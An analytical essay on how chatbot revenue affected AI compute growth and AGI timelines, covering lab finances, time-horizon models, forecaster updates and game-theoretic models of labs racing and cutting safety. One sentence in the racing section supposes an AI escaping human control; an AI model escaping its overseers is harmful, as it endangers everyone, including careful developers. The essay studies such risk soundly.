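Whether training compute could have kept growing fivefold a year without chatbot sales depends on how much training cost. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Starting from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020, that rate gives about $56 million in 2022, $690 million in 2024 and $8.5 billion in 2026. These figures are illustrative, since GPT-3 may not have cost exactly what the trend would predict. Experiments add considerably to the total.

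A company like Google or Microsoft could have paid the 2022 bill, and probably the 2024 bill, as ordinary research spending. Several labs had reason to try because they had seen GPT-3 outperform smaller models. Lohn and Musser also thought a government could easily afford a $2 billion model. Growth at roughly the actual rate through about 2024 therefore does not seem to have needed revenue from chatbots, though it needed a very wealthy backer that took language models seriously.

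A research programme on the scale of 2025 and 2026 costs tens of billions of dollars a year. Most companies could not run one without expecting a return, and an independent lab could not have run one at all without customers. Training compute would therefore probably have grown more slowly from about 2025 if chatbots had not sold. How much this would have delayed AGI depends on how strongly AI progress relies on compute.

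But this argument assumes that investors need to see sales. Impressive demonstrations might have persuaded them to fund several more years of growth. OpenAI's finances partly support this idea, since its revenue covered only about 38% of its costs in 2025 and investors supplied the rest. However, those investors could also see hundreds of millions of users and fast-growing revenue, and it's hard to believe they would have accepted a $20.9 billion operating loss from a company with neither.

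### Spending on sales that have not happened yet

Anthropic's customers now roughly cover its running costs, so it uses little of its investors' money to keep its service running. In the first nine months of 2026 it made an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, while its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

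Of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed, about $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, or roughly $105 billion a year. Its annualised revenue in October 2026 was about $80 billion, and customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. The rest of the money for these commitments has to come from sales not yet agreed or from new investors.

The labs make these promises early because they can't get large amounts of computing power at short notice for a good price. A large data centre takes about two years to build. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes how a lab loses money if it buys too much capacity and turns customers away if it buys too little. Anthropic has already paid more for computing because it had too little capacity. It attributed its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to $5.0 billion of computing on short contracts,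 which cost much more than its long ones, and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme.

Lenders have also started to rely on future sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the debt behind a construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created to buy racks of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments gradually repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the racks.

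Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, has promised to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of the debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the main part of it. They wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which has no such promise and is repaid last. A similar arrangement, in which Google supports the rent, raised about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Anthropic could thus use nearly $50 billion of equipment and buildings without having the cash to buy them, because suppliers and lenders shared the risk that its sales would be lower than expected.

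So far, expectations have more often been too low than too high. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that Anthropic expected sales of up to $18 billion in 2026. It sold more than that in the second and third quarters combined. However, its quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. Growth of 47% in a quarter is still very fast, but a company with a long lease owes the same payments even if its growth stops.

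Even the richest companies are running out of spare cash to invest. Epoch AI compared the capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle with the cash their businesses generate. Capex had been growing about 70% a year and the cash about 23%, so at those rates capex would catch up around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point by the middle of the year, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remained profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life, even though the money is due when it is built.

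Companies in this position can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Raising money this way makes spending depend less on current sales and gives outside investors more power to stop the growth. If those investors doubt that the customers will arrive, new construction could slow quickly even while sales are rising.

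Sources disagree about whether money is already the main limit. The Information argues that capital has become a bigger bottleneck than computing equipment, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost $50 billion. Its article drew on a discussion with executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and cannot borrow as easily as Google. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's debt reaches the opposite conclusion for the frontier labs in the near term. Chip rental prices support Epoch AI's view. The hourly price was about 30% higher in the spring of 2026 than at the start of the year, which suggests that buyers had money but could not find enough chips.

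OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. They have been growing partly by taking a larger share, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI works through a case in which the two labs start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, after which they can grow hardly any faster than the world's supply of chips.

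For the quadrupling to continue after that, the world would have to more than double its AI capex every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The forecasts that Vanguard collects show far less growth, with hyperscalers' capex at about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and barely higher in 2030. Flat spending would still add new, better chips every year, so the labs' computing power would keep growing, but much more slowly than it has since ChatGPT came out.

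## How much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of chatbots

In early 2023, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an argument about RLHF between Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka turned to money, and they estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Christiano said one to four weeks, and Habryka said eight to sixteen. Even sixteen weeks seems a small effect for a product that helped start a boom worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

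### An estimate in weeks

Habryka began by treating ChatGPT as equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He thought it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano found this estimate unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion even to OpenAI's valuation, since Codex, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E also made the company valuable. He also expected that, without ChatGPT, something else would soon have had the same effect on investors. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

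Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained what he was counting. Habryka guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano was probably happy to accept such an increase. Christiano guessed that it would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. His estimate of one to four weeks was for the overall delay to AGI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

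Habryka's estimate was higher largely because he expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go to AGI research. He had long guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research shortens timelines about ten times as much as a dollar spent on AI applications, so he multiplied the effect of the $10 billion by three to five, though he admitted that he didn't really know the right multiplier. He also thought that the money would attract further investment, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had changed the race dramatically, which can raise an average estimate a good deal even though it is unlikely.

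Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big companies invested $50 billion each, they could each hire about 55,000 people, and he found it hard to see how they could use so many so quickly. He suggested about $50 billion for the major companies together, which would make the same $10 billion an increase of 20%.

Christiano has also estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He "wildly" guessed that it sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

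### How compute turns into longer tasks

None of these figures came from an explicit quantitative model, so checking them requires estimating how much progress a given amount of compute produces. The most useful measure of progress here is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

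Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in programming and machine learning. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran AI models on the same ones, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(k(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

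Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $k$ sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted value $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because when $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. Models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

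A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, or do everything a person can do in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people timed were new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the code would often be much faster.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect this measure to compute. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the training compute, and $A$ the efficiency of the algorithms, meaning how far each unit of compute goes. They assume that

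$$Y = F(AC)$$

so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms lengthens the horizon by as much as doubling the training compute. They make almost no assumption about the function $F$.

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments use compute too. If $E$ is the compute for experiments, the model says that algorithms improve at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

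where $\lambda$ measures how much extra compute helps research and $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, that happens when

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

With compute growing as fast as it has been, algorithms approach this rate within months. If labs also divide their compute between training and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, the growth of the time horizon is

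$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{E+C}$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Extra compute helps in two ways, by making models bigger and by paying for the experiments that improve the algorithms. If $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

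Whitfill and colleagues infer that $\gamma$ is constant because time horizons and OpenAI's spending on compute have both grown steadily. But two things can grow steadily without one causing the other, so the researchers also looked at Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family come mainly from compute.

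On a graph with logarithmic scales, time horizons rose with training compute in roughly straight lines with similar slopes, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. That rose to 95% after a correction for how efficiently Meta and Alibaba had divided compute between model size and the amount of training text. The estimated $\gamma$ of about 0.45 means that doubling training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 37% longer.

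This is only weak evidence for the model, because there are only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other tests instead of measuring them directly. The model also implies that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, which agrees with earlier research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

They then used the model to forecast what would happen if compute grew as OpenAI projected in 2025, with growth slowing from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

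The lines for Llama and Qwen also flattened slightly at the top, which may mean that extra compute helps less as models get bigger. Allowing for this lengthens the forecast delays, from two years to seven for a one-week horizon, because developers need more compute for each further improvement and have to wait longer to get it.

### A one-off increase or faster growth

The model gives a simple way to convert compute into time. Suppose that compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that ChatGPT raised it by a fraction $x$ at every later date. Labs are then ahead by the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same increase:

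$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln g}$$

At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute, a one-off rise of 5% saves

$$\frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 5} \approx 0.030 \text{ years},$$

or about 11 days. A rise of 2% saves between four and five days. Christiano's guess of one to two weeks for a rise of 2–5% was therefore about right, if slightly high.

Habryka's estimate that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by eight to sixteen weeks requires a much larger increase in compute, a permanent rise of about 28–64%. Multiplying a 5% rise by three to five gives 15–25%, which saves between four and a half and seven weeks. The rest of his estimate has to come from follow-on investment and the small chance of a dramatic effect. The other commenter's suggested total of $50 billion would bring the result closer to Habryka's estimate, since it implies a 20% rise, which saves nearly six weeks even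 without a multiplier.

The results change a lot if chatbots made compute grow faster every year. Suppose that without them, compute had grown half as fast on a logarithmic scale from the start of 2023, multiplying by $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.2) each year instead of by 5. Four years of fivefold growth multiply compute by 625. At the slower rate, the same increase takes eight years, so models as capable as those of late 2026 would not arrive until late 2030.

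Halving the growth of compute might slow progress by slightly less than half. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which progress in algorithms depends partly on the number of human researchers. When they halved the growth of compute and left hiring alone, time horizons grew about 45% more slowly instead of 50%, so four years of progress would take a little over seven.

But assuming that training compute would have grown only half as fast from 2023 is probably too extreme, since its growth probably didn't depend on chatbots' sales until about 2025. The table compares several possibilities.

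| Without chatbots' success | Growth in compute | Models as capable as those of late 2026 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute misses a one-off 5% rise | 5 times a year throughout | 11 days later |
| Growth slows a little from 2025 | 3.5 times a year from 2025 | 7 months later |
| Growth is half as fast from 2025 | 2.2 times a year from 2025 | 2 years later |
| Growth is half as fast from 2023 | 2.2 times a year from 2023 | 4 years later |

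The two middle rows fit the history of AI spending best, so chatbots have probably brought today's models forward by between several months and two years. This is a rough judgement, because nobody knows how much compute would have grown without chatbots. The delay without them would also have kept lengthening for as long as compute grew more slowly. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, growth half as fast since the start of 2025 would have delayed it until the end of 2032.

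The estimates in weeks and the estimates in years are also based on different alternative histories. Christiano imagined that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT and that GPT-4 or another model had impressed investors a few months later. For compute to have grown half as fast, chatbots would have had to fail to attract customers, whoever made them. The two kinds of estimate could both be right, with the launch of ChatGPT having brought advanced AI forward by a few weeks and the commercial success of chatbots by a year or two.

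### Whether capability grew faster after ChatGPT

If chatbots sped up AI progress, the change might show up in measurements of what models can do. Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months on average (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the whole period fairly well, with no obvious bend at ChatGPT's launch in the middle of it.

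The pace seems to have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that time horizons on a larger set of tasks had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with its previous estimate of 109 days for the same period. At the new rate, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with a little over threefold on the older trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar acceleration in several measures of capability. It coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

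AI capabilities began improving faster about two years after ChatGPT's launch. ChatGPT could still have caused this, because the largest data centres paid for in 2023 would have opened around 2025. But the new training method, reinforcement learning (RL), is a good explanation even without extra investment. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to labs rapidly increasing the share of compute they spent on RL. That share could not keep growing as quickly once it was already large, so the article predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

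AI progress had not obviously slowed by November 2026, when METR published measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

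Some of the apparent acceleration may come from how it is measured. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons can rise faster across that range even if models are improving no faster than before.

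Other checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warned in May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on the tasks it was then using.

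The tests may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the benchmark gains from extra compute overstate how much closer that compute has brought AGI, which has to cope with ordinary, messy work.

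### When AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues' model linking compute to time horizons is based on the assumption that developers cannot improve algorithms faster just by having more or better researchers. This rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI at an accelerating rate without more compute. They say their model holds only until such a process begins.

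There is now some evidence about this from Anthropic. METR spent months studying how much the company's own AI was speeding up its research. In Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible. METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

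Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for a doubling also depends on including models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and otherwise no change of pace.

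If METR is right, progress depends less on compute growth than the model assumes, so a fall in investment would slow future progress less than the model predicts. Progress would still depend partly on compute, because AIs that do research need chips to run on.

But the labs' existing head start would not shrink. If compute had grown more slowly since 2025, Anthropic would have taken longer to build models good enough to help with its research, and the acceleration they caused would have started later too. On this view, chatbots caused AI to start speeding up its own development sooner. Progress after that point may be fast whether or not sales keep growing.

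### Whether the lost time would have come back

Christiano also argues that chatbots did not shorten timelines by much because slowing progress creates an overhang, meaning capability or spending that is available but unused. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer. They would have invested less at first, then rushed in once they noticed their mistake. Slowing the growth of training runs would likewise leave room for faster growth later, from a lower starting point. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he expects such effects to "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down.

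He also prefers the earlier start for its own sake. He thinks the world is safer if the training run that produces transformative AI costs $10 billion than if it costs $1 billion, because the higher figure leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending. He expects researchers to do most useful safety work when they can study systems that are close to dangerous.

Cheaper chips support his argument about catching up. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, an investor who waited four years would get about five times as much computing power for the same money. But chipmakers improved their products partly because the AI boom gave them so many customers, so chips might have become cheaper more slowly without the boom.

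Growth could also slow first in the world with popular chatbots. Labs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, and forecasters expect the biggest companies' capital spending to level off by 2030. A world without popular chatbots might reach the same limits a few years later, closing the gap without an unusual rush to catch up.

Catching up takes time, though, because new computing capacity is slow to build. Investors who recognised the value of language models at the end of 2026 could buy existing chips or take them from other uses, but the largest new data centres would not be ready until about the end of 2028. Factories also need time to increase their output of advanced chips.

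The size of the gap matters even more. In the case where compute grew half as fast for four years, the slower world ends up with a twenty-fifth as much compute as the faster one. If its compute then grew tenfold a year while the faster world's continued to grow fivefold, the slower world would narrow the gap by a factor of two each year and need more than four and a half years to catch up. Christiano gives no calculation to support the word "most", and most of a delay this long would not be made up unless growth in the faster world also slowed.

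His argument works better for the release of ChatGPT. GPT-4 was nearly ready, several companies already had large language models, and a few months of missing investment would have left a small gap that companies could plausibly have closed within a year. But if chatbots had never found many customers, no sudden discovery would have set off the rush.

### The claim that chatbots delayed AGI

Some researchers think that chatbots have delayed AGI. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of puzzles that test whether AI can reason about unfamiliar problems, said in a June 2024 interview that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed OpenAI for ending the open publication of frontier research, which had let labs build on each other's results. He also thought that excitement over language models, which he didn't consider a path to AGI, had drawn money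 and researchers away from other approaches.

Secrecy has increased. Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment removed information that could accelerate other developers. If Anthropic is right, withholding that information slows those developers down. But each lab still benefits from its own discoveries, and a few labs with enormous computing power may lose less from secrecy than a large academic field would.

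The claim that language models diverted effort from AGI has held up less well. If they had, progress should have stalled, or at least become less relevant to AGI. Instead, models have gone from completing tasks that take people a few minutes to ones that take several hours, and they seem to be speeding up AI research. An early version of Claude Mythos had an 80% time horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. Some neglected approach might have done even better, but nobody has demonstrated one.

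Some of Chollet's doubts still apply in a weaker form. Recent gains have depended heavily on RL, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. If the remaining progress towards AGI requires judgement that such training doesn't supply, developers may still need an approach they neglected during the boom. Even then, the boom has paid for many chips and engineers that could be useful for that approach.

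Chollet's estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay makes sense only if AGI is still decades away. If AGI arrives in 2030, his estimate implies that it would otherwise have arrived between 2020 and 2025, but nothing that other researchers were doing in 2020 suggests this.

Chatbots diverted less money from other kinds of AI research than it appears. Many investors came to AI because of chatbots, and not all of the money would otherwise have gone to other AI research. Researchers' attention is scarcer than money, and other approaches may have lost some of it to chatbots.

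### Why forecasts moved

After ChatGPT's launch, AI researchers expected advanced AI sooner than they had before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and compared their answers with those of 738 researchers surveyed in 2022. Between the two surveys, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The year for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116.

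A shift of thirteen years in a single year is larger than the four years in the most extreme case above, and far larger than the effects measured in weeks. Most of it must come from people learning about progress that had already happened. ChatGPT showed many of them for the first time how good language models were, as Christiano had said. Some of the shift could be a real effect, since a researcher who saw investors rushing in might reasonably have expected faster progress.

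The dates themselves are not very reliable. Machines that are better than people at every task should be able to do every job, yet the researchers put these two events 69 years apart. Their answers clearly depended on the wording of the question. Comparing answers to the same question in two surveys avoids some of this problem, but it doesn't show whether either date was reasonable.

Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, also now expect AGI sooner. In a tournament that closed at the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch, they gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a different question, asked in April and May 2026. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most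 of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this agreement in 2047 if it happens.

Together these two answers imply a chance of about 40% by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure for 2050. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ. The 2026 question required a system on sale to the public that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as their labour. The panel's AI experts gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2050.

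Even these forecasts may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. When forecasters correct for having underestimated progress, their predicted dates for advanced AI move closer, even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

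The largest recent shift followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Before this, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

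Lifland and colleagues named the METR report as their biggest single reason. The report's guess was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. Several simpler extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

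In this case forecasters learned of a real acceleration, so the date probably moved closer, and they also learned that it had already been closer than they thought. Chatbots' success may have contributed to the acceleration by paying for the chips and for the coding models that Anthropic now uses in its own research. But the change in the forecast can't measure that contribution, because the forecasters did not estimate how fast AI would be advancing if chatbots had never sold.

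## How a successful product widened the race

If chatbots brought AGI forward by a year or two, alignment researchers lost that much time. The loss is worse if developers are also in a race rather than ordinary competition, moving faster than they think safe because they expect their rivals not to wait.

A race to build AGI may differ from a race between phone makers in two ways. A phone maker that is slower to release a better camera sells fewer phones, but the first company to build AGI might gain a lead that no rival could close, so being slightly early could be very valuable. And while a faulty phone mostly harms its maker and buyers, an AI disaster would harm careful developers as well as the careless one if the AI escaped human control. A lab that speeds up therefore keeps the whole benefit of being early but bears only part of the danger it adds. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible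 AI Development* (2019) warned that competition between AI companies could create a collective action problem of this kind.

The heads of the leading labs have described their own position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable deal was very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make when nobody expects a pause. In September Amodei went further and called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon backed him, but that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

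### How much safety a racing team gives up

An influential model of an AI race is nine years older than ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined $n$ teams competing to build the first true AI, under these rules:

- Each team's capability, $c$, is a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
- Each team chooses a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
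- The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$. The number $e$, which they call enmity, measures how much teams mind losing. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of $\mu$ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If $\mu$ is 10, most differences in skill are bigger than 1. If $\mu$ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions will beat any rival that takes all of them.

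Suppose there are two teams, $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50%, and neither team has a reason to change its level. A team that cut its level by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, or 0.5, so the team would gain 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins would be 0.01 less likely to end well, so it would also lose 0.005, which cancels the gain.

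With five teams at the same safety level, the same cut still gains 0.005 but costs only 0.002, because each team would have won only a fifth of the time. So all five keep cutting until they reach a level of 0.2, where the chance of disaster is 80%. The general result is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with complete safety whenever this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams and greater enmity both make the race more dangerous, and it becomes safer when skill matters more.

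Each extra team adds less danger than the one before. In this example, the chance of disaster is 67% with three teams, 80% with five and 86% with seven. If the model is roughly right, the three labs racing before ChatGPT had already created much of the danger a larger field could create.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, $\Delta$, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the runner-up has to choose a level just below $s-\Delta$, which is also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. The two are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so the leader can be that careful without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, but this level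 is close to zero when the lead is very small.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when $\mu$ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. This is no longer a good description, because labs constantly test their own models, and anyone can buy access to a competitor's product and test that too.

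The rule that more teams mean more danger has one exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. With $\mu$ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race.

The model helps identify what chatbots might have changed (the number of teams, how much they mind losing and what they know about each other), but these percentages are not forecasts.

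### Customers, luck and the chance to stop

The 2013 model has a single prize at the end of the race, but chatbots bring in money along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) comes closer to this situation. In each round of its race, the teams share a fixed income from their current products in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety moves faster. If a careless team is one and a half times as fast as a careful one, it gets 60% of that income in every round. Companies that sell chatbots therefore have a reason to hurry even if they think AGI is decades away.

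But a market can also make a race gentler, if customers are willing to switch to a later product. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built this into a model of the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any lab ruins all of them. Each lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least

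$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the threshold would be just $r$, because nobody could get ahead. With Gan's numbers, three racing labs demand a reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, and labs under a common rule demand 0.25%.

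| Labs | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set $\kappa$ so that three labs would match those figures. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the figures, but those differences also depend on the scenario. As in the older model, adding a third competitor does more harm than adding a fifth.

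When Gan halves the value of a head start, the risk with three labs falls from 75% to 49%. The history of chatbots gives some reason to think head starts are worth less than people feared. OpenAI's early lead did not stop Anthropic, which began selling its models years later, from building a huge business. However, AGI might be a harder prize to share than the market for coding assistants, since a lab that had it could use it to improve its own research.

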